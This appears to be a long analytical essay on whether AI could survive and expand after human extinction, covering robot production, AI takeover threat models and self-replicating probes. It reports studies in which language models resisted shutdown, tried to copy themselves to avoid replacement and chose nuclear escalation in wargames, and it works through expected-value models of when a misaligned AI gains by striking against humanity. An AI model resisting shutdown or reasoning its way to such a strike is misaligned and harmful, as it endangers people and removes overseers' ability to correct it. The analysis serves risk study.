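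Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people machines would need to keep going. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the 100 million or a billion robots that could replace human workers. He argues that even a society in which AI made all the decisions and people followed orders through earpieces would need tens of millions of people. This is because the leftover jobs are scattered across the world, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. Cotra thinks AIs might get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people. But her guess for today is also tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain to check.

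Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that later AIs may be able to learn an unfamiliar job by reading the textbooks, doing it badly and improving by trial and error. Who is right depends partly on when the people die, since a plague before that training would destroy the knowledge, while a later one might destroy little of it.

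Collier suggested that the incentive to automate chip factories is enormous, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Lee agreed that new factories would be profitable but questioned whether they would run much faster if machines replaced the workers. He assumes that chipmakers have already automated most routine tasks and that people remain mainly to fix machines that go wrong. He expects companies in general to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, which would be good business but leave every factory dependent on people.

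The incentive is also weaker further up the supply chain, as Collier pointed out. There is little profit in automating the last awkward task at a supplier of pump seals, yet the machines would need pump seals. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem, because she thinks physical work will follow the same course as software. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training. General-purpose robots would remove the need for a business case for each small task, but if robots stay specialised, the last 1% could take much longer than the rest.

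AIs might also do without ordinary robots. Cotra thinks very capable AIs could direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living cells show that such machines are physically possible, and cells can repair themselves, unlike steel and plastic. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it might take decades to develop. He compares it with flight, where engineers can build a jet but not a bird that lands on a branch. Critics add that a microscopic machine would have too little computing power to act intelligently, so a larger computer would have to control the swarm and would itself need power and repairs. That objection is not decisive, because the swarm could grow larger machines, as cells grow brains.

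### Robot production in 2026

Lee said that a rapid take-off in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. That take-off may have begun. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. According to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

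Counts of humanoid robot shipments are not exact. For the first half of the year, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, while Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. All the counts show growth of several hundred per cent in a year.

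The robots' uses are less impressive. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that 22,000 were shipped in the half-year and that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. TechNode reports that over 70% went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but "commercial" may include robots rented out to dance at shopping centres. Li (2026) raises the same doubts as Lee in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writing that the industry has shown it can build robots in large numbers and now has to show that they can work reliably and cheaply enough to be worth buying.

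If output is 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubles every year, the total ever built would pass ten million in 2033, within Cotra's ten years. Components would become a problem before then. Each humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, and Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present supply would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think suppliers can expand, and that if demand surged at the end of 2027, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

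The calculation assumes human staff throughout. Factories making ten million humanoids a year would employ between 40,000 and 120,000 people, not counting those who mine the metal or make the gears. Existing factory automation also depends on people. Manufacturers install about 570,000 robotic arms a year, but most are bolted to the floor and repeat a few movements, and people bring them parts and fix them. Annual production of arms doubles only about every eight years.

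### Starting from scavenged parts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI could be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense with far less than a complete industrial economy on the day people die. He imagines that everyone drops dead and leaves behind one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip connected to a solar panel and controlling a robot or two. The robots collect more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from scrap. Byrnes sees no reason for this to stop, since there are usable chips in ordinary homes and, he thinks, hundreds of millions more in data centres.

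Critics reply that robots, chips and panels all depend on modern industry and would wear out before the AI could make new ones. Whether they are right depends on two rates. Let each working robot build *b* new robots a year, and let *f* be the rate at which robots break beyond repair, so that the average robot lasts 1/*f* years. The population grows only if

*b* > *f*

In other words, each robot has to build more than one replacement in its lifetime. After *t* years, a starting population of *N*₀ will on average have become

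*N*₀e^((*b* − *f*)*t*)

Suppose a robot takes eight months to build another, so *b* is 1.5. If robots last two years, *f* is 0.5, and ten of them become about 220,000 in a decade. If they last only six months, *f* is 2, and the ten dwindle to one in less than five years. These numbers are invented, but they show how a shorter lifespan can turn rapid growth into extinction.

Repairs matter just as much. A robot that breaks down every week has 52 breakdowns a year. If other robots can fix 95% of them, *f* is 2.6 and the population shrinks, but if they can fix 98%, *f* is about 1 and the population grows. The break-even point is about 97%, so Lee is right to emphasize repair so strongly.

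A single robot might also break before it had built anything. In the simplest model, with constant rates and independent failures, the chance that a line starting from *n* robots dies out is (*f*/*b*)*ⁿ* when *b* is larger than *f*. If *b* is 1.5 and *f* is 0.5, the chance is one in three for a single robot and about 1 in 59,000 for ten. Byrnes's minimum is therefore risky, but he expects many such robots to exist, scattered around the world.

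The critics' main objection was about electricity. One argued that the generators would fail within weeks. On finding that Byrnes had given his AI its own solar panel, the critic conceded that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully. Power would still limit the AI more than the example suggests. A large data-centre chip draws 700 watts or more, while a 400-watt panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each chip would need about ten panels and a battery. The biggest AI models also run on several chips. But Byrnes assumes that future AI will be far more efficient.

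Scavenging can only postpone the problem of making chips. If a stock of *S* chips decays at a rate *d* per year, and the AIs need at least *K* of them to run their industry, they have to start making their own within

ln(*S*/*K*)/*d* years

If there were 100 million chips at the start and 5% failed each year, the number would fall to the required minimum of one million in 92 years. If 20% failed each year, it would take 23 years. The critic who later conceded the point about solar power had earlier guessed that AIs that hadn't first automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. After 300 years of losing 5% a year, they would have about 30 chips left.

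Byrnes thinks the AIs could be much quicker, because they would not need the human supply chain. Chipmakers chose their methods to keep costs down. Electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons, can make finer patterns than the best light-based machines and needs far simpler equipment. But it is so slow that matching a modern factory might take millions of machines in warehouses covering square kilometres. No company would pay for that, though AIs with no competitors and decades to spare might build it. They might also learn to grow computers from living tissue, since brains show that this is possible.

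Byrnes makes a good case that a capable AI with working robots would not need a whole economy to start from. But his argument depends on robots that can build more robots, and nobody has made any that can do this without human help. If a plague killed everyone in December 2026, *b* would be zero, and the chips would sit without power until they decayed.

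## Could a misaligned AI destroy itself along with humanity?

An AI that killed everyone today would lose its electricity as quickly as it would after a plague, because nobody would be left to staff the power stations. In 2022, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replied that both sides can lose a conflict and concluded that an AI that killed everyone today would be killing itself. With nobody to run the grid or replace its chips, which the group estimates last five to seven years, the AI would soon stop running.

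Most critics accept this but expect a capable AI to see the danger and wait. One commenter on the LessWrong post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" is transformative AI) doubts that an AI able to plan on this scale would make "such an obvious lethal mistake". Another thinks the easiest path to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. An AI that had already taken control could take that long, since it would have no deadline.

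The waiting AI would therefore build infrastructure before attacking. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, another LessWrong post, describes an AI that gains power in one country, builds an economy of robots there and only then attacks. The title is slightly too strong, because the post concedes that an AI without robots could still kill everyone, though it would not survive afterwards.

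### What would have to go wrong

The case for waiting rests on five premises:

1. The AI has goals that it can serve only by continuing to run.
2. Without people, it would stop running.
3. It knows this.
4. It expects to do better by waiting than by striking at once.
5. Nobody else, human or machine, kills everyone in the meantime.

If all five premises are true, the AI leaves humanity alive until the second premise, that it needs people, stops being true. It could then kill everyone and carry on, so Earth would still have an intelligent successor. For people and machines to perish together, the AI would usually have to still need people, and at least one of the other four premises would have to be false. The exception is a catastrophe violent enough to destroy even machines that could have survived without people. An AI could also outlive humanity and break down later.

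Let *u* be the probability that a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no machines able to last without people, and *v* the probability that any machines it does leave fail later. Then

P(machines die out, given extinction) = *u* + (1 − *u*)*v*

If *u* is 20% and *v* is 10%, the answer is 28%. The value of *u* depends heavily on when machines become self-sufficient, and Cotra and Lee differ by decades on when that will happen.

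### Striking before it is ready

An AI might attack early because it expected its makers to shut it down or replace it with a rival. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, treats this as a choice between two streams of reward. The AI earns one unit in every step of time that it runs. It values each later step at γ times the one before, so a γ close to 1 means a patient AI. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability *p* in each step. If it strikes, it pays a cost *C* but is then safe for ever. The two choices are worth

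cooperate: 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

strike: γ/(1 − γ) − *C*

With γ at 0.99 and *p* at 1%, cooperating is worth 50.25 units, and striking is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses by striking. The AI should strike unless it would lose more than 48.75 units, equivalent to nearly 49 steps of normal running.

Saklakov assumes that a strike always succeeds and that waiting never improves the AI's prospects. Both assumptions favour striking, and both are wrong for an AI that still needs people. If the AI would survive its attack with probability *s*, striking is worth only 99*s* − *C*, where *C* is the AI's loss from striking. If *C* is one unit, *s* must be above 52% for striking to be the better choice, and an AI about to lose its power supply would have a far lower chance of surviving.

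Waiting can be added with a simpler model, in which the AI cares only about whether it ends up secure. Suppose that a strike today would kill everyone with probability *k*, and that the machines would then last without people with probability *m*. Suppose also that the AI could instead wait *T* years, with a yearly risk *p* of shutdown or replacement, and then have a probability *s* of securing its future. It does better to strike now if

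*km* > (1 − *p*)^*T* × *s*

Suppose *k* is 50%, *m* is 10%, *s* is 90% and the wait is ten years. These numbers are invented, but they show how large the risk of shutdown has to be.

| Yearly risk of shutdown or replacement | Chance of a secure future if the AI waits | Chance if it strikes now |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% | 5% |
| 25% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 5% |

The AI should wait unless its yearly risk of being switched off is above about 25%. If it is certain that its makers will switch it off tomorrow, even a strike with a 5% chance of success is better than waiting. But the strike would still probably be fatal, and mutual destruction would be nine times as likely as victory. In this example, the strike has a 5% chance of leaving the AI alive and humanity dead, a 45% chance of destroying both, and a 50% chance of leaving human survivors.

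People's fears could increase the risk. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model of why states go to war. Goldstein notes that when one side is growing stronger, the other has a reason to attack before it is too late. An AI whose abilities were improving would gain by waiting, but people might therefore shut it down, and the AI, expecting this, might strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same problem as a security dilemma.

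The comparison leaves out a better option for the AI, which is to take control without killing anyone. If it had a 20% chance of doing that, and then the same 90% chance of becoming self-sufficient while people kept working, its overall chance of success would be 18%. An early strike that kills everyone makes sense only if killing people is much easier than controlling them. That is possible, since AI Impacts thinks an AI would struggle to get all the scattered specialists it needed to cooperate.

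An AI's reason to risk a strike also depends on what its replacement would want. Suppose an AI faces a 40% yearly risk of replacement, but its replacement would achieve a tenth of what the original AI wants. Doing nothing is then worth about 10% of getting everything it wants, twice as much as striking. An AI would have the most reason to strike if its replacement wanted something entirely different.

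### Evidence from today's models

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the most comprehensive of the studies testing whether AI models resist shutdown. In that study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models got round the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the researchers told them to comply, resistance fell to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% in its o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% with the most forceful wording.

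Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. This is some evidence that models don't resist to avoid being replaced, at least when the request is clear and comes with a reason.

Newer results are less comforting. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in simulated conversations in which a person left the model to carry out a decision about itself, such as handing its work to a successor. The models tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models blocked what the person wanted in 24% of episodes when they faced deletion, and in 12% when they faced only a restriction. Promising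 to store a retired AI so that someone could restart it might therefore reduce its motive to resist.

None of these tests gave the model a way to kill anyone. Some models had less harmful options and occasionally took them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs after learning that it would be replaced.

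*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes simulations that come closer to a desperate gamble. Payne had three models, all since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In two of the deadline games, a player facing certain defeat won with a nuclear strike on the last turn. This is weak evidence about how an AI would defend itself, because the models were playing human leaders and had nothing of their own to lose. But it fits the table above, in which a deadline makes a bad gamble worth taking.

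If an AI killed everyone before it became self-sufficient, backups would not save it. A copy would need the same power grid as the original, and so would any rival AI that was not yet self-sufficient.

### Getting its own dependence wrong

An AI could also kill everyone because it wrongly believed it could survive without people. AI Impacts argues that it could be confident of rebuilding its supply chain only if it had practised the work, and people would easily notice practice on that scale. Without practice, it would have to rely on skills it had never tried. Better robot hands would not be enough, because most people need years to learn a trade even with good hands.

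One reader objected that AI Impacts makes the problem look harder than it is by not imagining an AI that is seriously trying to solve it. Such an AI might start from scavenged chips, as Byrnes imagines. That is a fair point, but this approach also gives the AI more chances to make a mistake. It would be relying on a forecast of decades of engineering that no machine had ever done, and would find out whether the forecast was right only after killing everyone who could help.

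A weaker AI might not foresee that it would still need people to maintain it. A LessWrong commenter compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In the commenter's scenario, an AI playing the part of a villain seizes computers, power and communications without thinking through the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the right people, but no one is left to answer.

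Models made similar mistakes in Payne's games, though about opponents and not power supplies. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Flash noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it predicted restraint anyway and lost to a nuclear attack. In another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but it escalated sharply on the same turn.

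The number of AIs matters as well. If *n* systems could each kill everyone, and each has a probability *e* of wrongly deciding that it is ready, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

1 − (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*

With *e* at 1%, the chance of at least one such error is 1% for one system and 63% for a hundred. This assumes that the systems' errors are independent, which would not be true of a hundred copies of one model. It also assumes that the more careful systems do nothing to stop the reckless one, although its error would destroy them too.

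### Indifference to survival

Everything so far assumes that the AI wants to keep running, but it might not. Thorstad argues that survival can serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, so nobody can predict what the agent will do without knowing how it weighs those goals. He uses this point to question whether AIs would resist shutdown, but it also weakens the case for waiting, because an AI that doesn't mind being switched off has no reason to keep its engineers alive.

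AI Impacts concedes that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do the equivalent. But it adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources, which is the usual explanation for why an AI would kill everyone. Saklakov's formulas likewise imply that an AI with a discount factor (γ) of 0.5 would care so little about the future that it would not attack even if attacking carried no penalty and it faced a 50% risk of shutdown at every step.

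The dangerous case is narrower and involves an AI whose goal is complete once everyone is dead. For instance, someone might build an AI to end human suffering, and it might find that the surest method was to kill all humans. Its goal would remain achieved even if it lost power a week later. If its goal also covered animal suffering, it might wipe out the species that could have evolved intelligence after us.

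Current AI models may often be indifferent to their own survival. Zhang and colleagues' models showed no self-preservation in almost three-quarters of episodes. But a model that lets people switch it off is usually doing what they want, so there is little reason to expect it to try to kill them. No experiment has found a model that is both indifferent to its own survival and inclined to kill people.

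An AI of this kind would not protect its own backups, but it would have no particular reason to destroy other machines. Another AI that was already self-sufficient would probably survive.

### People with AI-designed weapons

An AI with no goals of its own could still contribute to human extinction if people used it to kill. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. It had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. A future group with similar aims could use an AI to get the expertise that Aum lacked.

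Few people would want to use such a weapon. The LessWrong post on robotic infrastructure notes that a biological attack on the whole world would also kill most people in the attackers' own country, which ought to deter governments. The remaining risk comes from groups that want everyone to die, and from governments or laboratories that release a pathogen by accident. To cause extinction, the pathogen would still have to reach isolated communities.

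This route requires the least from AI, only a system that is good at biology and will help. Until machines can keep running without people, a plague that killed everyone would also end the machines and their backups.

### War between AI systems

Two AIs might destroy each other and kill humanity in the process. Goldstein wrote his model for a war between AI and people, but it works equally well for a war between two AIs. The two sides compete for a pool of resources, and war would destroy a fraction *d* of it. A side that gives itself a probability *p* of winning values the war at *p*(1 − *d*) of the pool. If the two sides' values add up to less than the whole pool, some way of sharing it is better for both than fighting.

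Suppose war would destroy 20% of what two sides are competing for. If each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects war to yield 48% of the original total, and a deal is possible because these expectations add up to 96%. If each thinks it has a 65% chance, they add up to 104%, and no deal can satisfy both. But if war would destroy more than half the total, even two sides certain of victory would do better to share. A war that ended all machines would destroy everything, so overconfidence about winning could not be the only cause. At least one side would also have to underestimate the damage, distrust any deal or start the war by accident.

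Payne's simulations included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one. A model's move led to all-out nuclear war three times. In two of these cases, an accident escalated a move by GPT-5.2 that was already drastic. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. No model ever made a concession, although the game offered eight, from a minor gesture to complete surrender.

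One side might also win. In a speculative essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody predicts a sudden, silent purge that leaves a single AI in charge, but admits that permanent destruction would be hard to guarantee because the loser might have hidden or dormant copies. A single winner with working power stations would be an intelligent successor. To leave no successor, the war would have to kill every human and wreck all the industry that both sides depended on. Machines already spread across several continents would be hard to wipe out, for the same reason that scattered groups of people are.

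### Winning and then breaking down

An AI that survived humanity would still have to keep itself working. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a LessWrong post from 2016, proposes that most AIs with goals hostile to their makers might also be unstable. An AI's goals might contradict each other, or change whenever it examined them. It might also suffer an *ontological crisis*, in which it learns that the world is not made of the things its goals refer to. For example, an AI built to protect souls would face this crisis if it concluded that souls don't exist.

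Most such AIs would crash before they did much harm, and a few might fix their flaws as they improved themselves. The post focuses on those in between, which could become very powerful without becoming stable and then destroy both themselves and their civilisation. It points out that flawed minds can gain power, as humans have, but offers no evidence that many AIs would fall into this middle range.

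The main reply is that, before it failed, an AI could launch a *self-replicating probe*, a spacecraft that uses material at its destination to build copies of itself and send them on. A simple probe with fixed instructions could not rethink its goals, so it would be immune to a philosophical crisis and could keep spreading after the AI was gone. According to the post, however, most AIs might never build such probes, an unstable AI would probably come across destructive technologies first, and any probe able to cross the galaxy might need enough intelligence to fail in the same way.

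Much depends on whether the AI lasts long enough to launch its first probe. If it breaks down at a rate *h* per year and needs *L* years to launch one, its chance of launching one is e^(−*hL*). With *L* at 50 years, the chance is 61% if *h* is 1%, but only 0.7% if *h* is 10%. An AI that had run a planet's industry for decades would probably have a low *h*, since the least stable AIs would have failed already.

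The proposal explains the silent sky only if nearly every AI destroys itself before launching a working probe. If 100,000 civilisations had built unstable AIs, and only one in 10,000 of those AIs had launched a working probe first, there would still have been about ten launches. An AI from Earth would be a single case, so the proposal could be right about our future even if it does not explain why we see nobody else.

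Tampering with its own reward could also make a victorious AI stop working. Developers train many AIs by giving them a numerical reward for success, and an AI in full control of its hardware could set that number to the maximum. According to Chin, researchers at Palisade Research suspect that training on maths and coding already teaches models to find shortcuts around obstacles. But an AI that wanted its high score to last would have to maintain the power supply and guard the computer, perhaps for billions of years. An AI would let both decay only if it cared about its score at that moment and nothing later.

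Backup copies would help only if they differed. Identical copies might all discover the trick and stop working at the same time. If the copies varied, those that stopped maintaining their machines would die out, and the rest could take over their chips and power stations.

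## Would an AI that survived spread through the galaxy?

An AI that outlived humanity and kept its industry running would be a successor, but the rest of the galaxy would still be empty if it never left the solar system. Other stars are much farther away than the planets. Light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, and 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

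### How a self-replicating probe would work

An AI would not have to build a spacecraft for every star. It could send out a few self-replicating probes, each of which would build more when it arrived. Engineers often call these von Neumann probes, because John von Neumann worked out the theory of self-copying machines in the 1940s. One cycle might go like this:

1. A launcher at home, such as a long electromagnetic gun or a powerful laser, accelerates the probe, so the probe needs no fuel for its departure.
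2. The probe coasts for decades or millennia with almost everything switched off.
3. It fires a rocket to slow down near the target star.
4. It lands on an asteroid and unfolds solar panels.
5. It mines the asteroid and builds a factory.
6. The factory builds a launcher and new probes, and sends them to other stars.

If every probe led to two more, 38 rounds of doubling would produce more probes than the Milky Way has stars (roughly 250 billion). But the line could die out. To keep spreading, each probe must lead, on average, to more than one that also builds and launches probes, so a factory that launched three would need more than a third of them to succeed. The AI at home could improve the odds by launching thousands.

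### The energy needed to launch them

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach, a far larger project than settling one. For power, robots would first set up one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They would use the electricity to mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where factories would turn it into mirrors and solar collectors. These would beam power back to Mercury, speeding up the mining. Each batch of material would take five years to process, but because the power supply grows exponentially, Mercury would be gone in 31 years. The result would be a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors that captures much of the Sun's light.

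Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that the launchers waste half of that. Sending two 35-ton probes at half the speed of light to each of 116 million galaxies would then use about 30 minutes of the swarm's power. Sending two 15-ton probes at 80% of light speed to each of 762 million galaxies would take the six hours in the paper's title. Almost all of each probe's mass is a rocket for braking, and the self-copying machine weighs only 30 grams. If the machine weighed 500 tons, the launches would take about 900 years for the slower probes and 11,000 years for the faster ones.

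Settling the Milky Way could begin with much less. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed. It would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in half a day. At 10% of light speed, it would need a hundred times as much, or 52 days of the station's output. An AI that could run anything like a modern economy could supply that much energy without using material from Mercury.

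### How long it takes to cross the galaxy

Suppose that probes travel at a speed *v*, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, and stop every *L* light years for *R* years to build copies. The time to cross a galaxy *D* light years wide is

*T* = *D*/*v* + (*D*/*L*) × *R*

The table below sets *D* at 100,000 light years and *R* at 500 years. The 500 years come from the engineer Robert Freitas's detailed 1980 design for a self-copying probe, which Armstrong and Sandberg consider extraordinarily conservative.

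| Speed | Travel alone | With a stop every 10 light years | With a stop every 100 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006% of light speed (Voyager 1) | 1.8 billion years | 1.8 billion years | 1.8 billion years |
| 1% | 10 million years | 15 million years | 10.5 million years |
| 10% | 1 million years | 6 million years | 1.5 million years |
| 50% | 200,000 years | 5.2 million years | 700,000 years |

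The Milky Way is more than 10 billion years old, so even the slowest crossing would take less than a fifth of its age. Fast probes that make short hops spend most of their time building copies of themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg would avoid this by launching probes from home to almost every star at once, so settling the galaxy would take little longer than the journey.

In simulations, probes explore the galaxy much faster if they can copy themselves. *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012) modelled a single probe at the speed of today's spacecraft. Swinging past stars to pick up speed, as Voyager did with planets, cut its travel time a hundredfold, but without mass production humans would still struggle to explore the galaxy within the present age of the universe. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*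 (2013), Nicholson and Forgan let the probes copy themselves, which cut exploration times by up to another thousandfold. The last few stars took longer than necessary because the probes followed simple rules and got in each other's way, but Nicholson and Forgan concluded that such a fleet could explore the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's lifetime.

Expansion might also stop before it reached every star. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) argues that settlers would stop when new colonies were no longer worth founding, which might happen with anywhere from 1% to 99% of habitable planets occupied. Even at 1%, the galaxy would be inhabited. The paper predicts that expansion through the galaxy's habitable zone would reach this stopping point within a billion years.

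### Dust, braking and the smallest possible factory

A fast probe could hit a speck of dust and explode. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe could survive an impact with the energy of a hand grenade, which a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram would deliver at 99% of light speed. They calculate that about one probe in 31 would survive the longest trips between galaxies, so they would send 40 to each galaxy. But with ten times as much dust, only one probe in 700 trillion would get through.

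Space inside the galaxy is dustier than the space between galaxies, so the fastest probes might be useless here. Slower probes are much safer. A grain would have to be about 120,000 times heavier to destroy a probe at 1% of light speed than to destroy one of the fastest probes, and heavy grains are much rarer.

Slowing down is harder than setting off, because the probe has to carry its own fuel for braking, and the rocket also has to slow down whatever fuel it has not yet burned. If *I* is the rocket's effective exhaust speed as a fraction of light speed, the ratio of the probe's mass before braking to its mass afterwards is

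e^(artanh(*v*)/*I*)

For Armstrong and Sandberg's nuclear fission rocket, *I* is about 0.04. Stopping a 30-gram machine from 80% of light speed would take a rocket of 32 million tons. From 50%, it would take 31 tons, and from 10%, less than 400 grams.

Armstrong and Sandberg say that their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest parts of the design. If the fission rocket released half as much energy from its fuel, the probe travelling at 50% of light speed would have to be about 300 times heavier at launch, but the one travelling at 10% only about three times heavier. Since travelling slowly makes dust and braking easier to deal with, they are poor reasons for an AI to stay at home.

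The size of the smallest factory that can copy itself is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg base their 30-gram figure on living things. An acorn weighs about a gram and uses sunlight to build a tree that makes more acorns, but it has soil, water and air to work with and doesn't have to make computer chips. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that no known engineering would lead to the tiniest self-copying machines, and they take Freitas's 500 tons as an upper limit. Even 500 tons may be too low, since chips now depend on a supply chain that covers much of the Earth, and nobody knows how far an AI could shrink it.

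An AI could send something bigger, though, such as a million-ton factory. Launching it at 1% of light speed, with fuel to stop, would take about ten years of humanity's present energy use. That is a lot of energy for a young machine economy but very little for one with a Dyson swarm. Ivliev adds that probes would not need to copy themselves completely. They could carry spare parts, repair each other and launch new probes only from the most developed sites.

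The machines would also have to last. At 1% of light speed, the trip to the nearest star takes 420 years, and no machine with electronics has worked for even a quarter of that time. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that a probe could keep its contents inert on the way, as a seed does. They accept that an unknown limit may exist on how long machines can function or how much they can automate. Nobody has found such a limit, but it would confine any surviving AI to the solar system.

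### Why almost any AI might want to expand

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2014 book. Applied to space travel, the argument goes:

1. The AI has a final goal and chooses whatever serves it best.
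2. For most final goals, it would help to survive longer and have more matter and energy.
3. Other star systems contain enormous amounts of matter and energy, and an AI with copies in several of them could survive a disaster in one.
4. Probes cost very little compared with what they could bring.
5. Most AIs that can launch probes will therefore do so.

The argument is strongest for an AI with an endless goal, such as making paperclips or calculating the digits of π. Each extra star would let it make more paperclips or calculate more digits. Even if each probe had only a one-in-a-million chance of success, launching them would be worthwhile.

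An AI with a goal that it can finish has much less reason to spread through the galaxy. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would delay the delivery, and afterwards the AI would have nothing left to gain. The usual reply is that the AI could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it might use ever more resources to check. Whether it would depends on how much certainty it wants. Its reason to spread also depends on whether the task stays finished. A delivery does, but an AI that had to guard a museum for ever would eventually need to leave Earth, because the Sun will swell and scorch the planet in a few billion years. Even then, the AI could move to one other star without spreading to the rest.

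An AI might also discount the future, as in Saklakov's model. Suppose it values energy wherever its copies use it, and that energy available in *t* years is worth γ*ᵗ* as much as energy now. Launching Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe at 10% of light speed takes about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the energy that the Sun gives out in a year. If the probe eventually captured one year's output from a similar star, the launch would be worthwhile when

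γ*ᵗ* > 4 × 10⁻¹⁹

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 per year, the AI would launch if it expected to get the energy within about 400 years, which is long enough for the nearest stars. With γ at 0.5, the limit is 61 years. The trip alone would take 42 years, leaving 19 to build an industry, so this AI would probably stay at home.

An AI with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 would place almost no value on reaching the far side of the galaxy. But a copy of it at the next star would repeat the calculation from its own present and launch another copy. Successive copies could therefore cross the galaxy even though none of them planned to.

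The AI most likely to stay in the solar system is one that has set its own reward to the maximum and only wants to keep it there. The Sun supplies far more power than its computer could use, and self-copying probes might become rivals that threatened the computer. It might still send guards to nearby stars, and it would need somewhere to go before the Sun died. But if it counted its copies' rewards as its own, its goal would again be endless, because it could always add to the total by making more copies.

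### What philosophers dispute

Gallow uses decision theory to test how far instrumental convergence holds when nobody knows what an AI wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent and picks its desires at random from all possible desires. The agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options with different consequences. With more options, he finds that it leans slightly towards those that leave less to chance. He also finds biases towards keeping its desires as they are and towards options that give it more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or resources.

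Gallow also argues that an AI would not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people answer that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so people who give this answer are assuming they know what the AI wants. His objection weakens the fourth premise above, because even though probes take little energy, an AI might strongly dislike having copies that it could not supervise.

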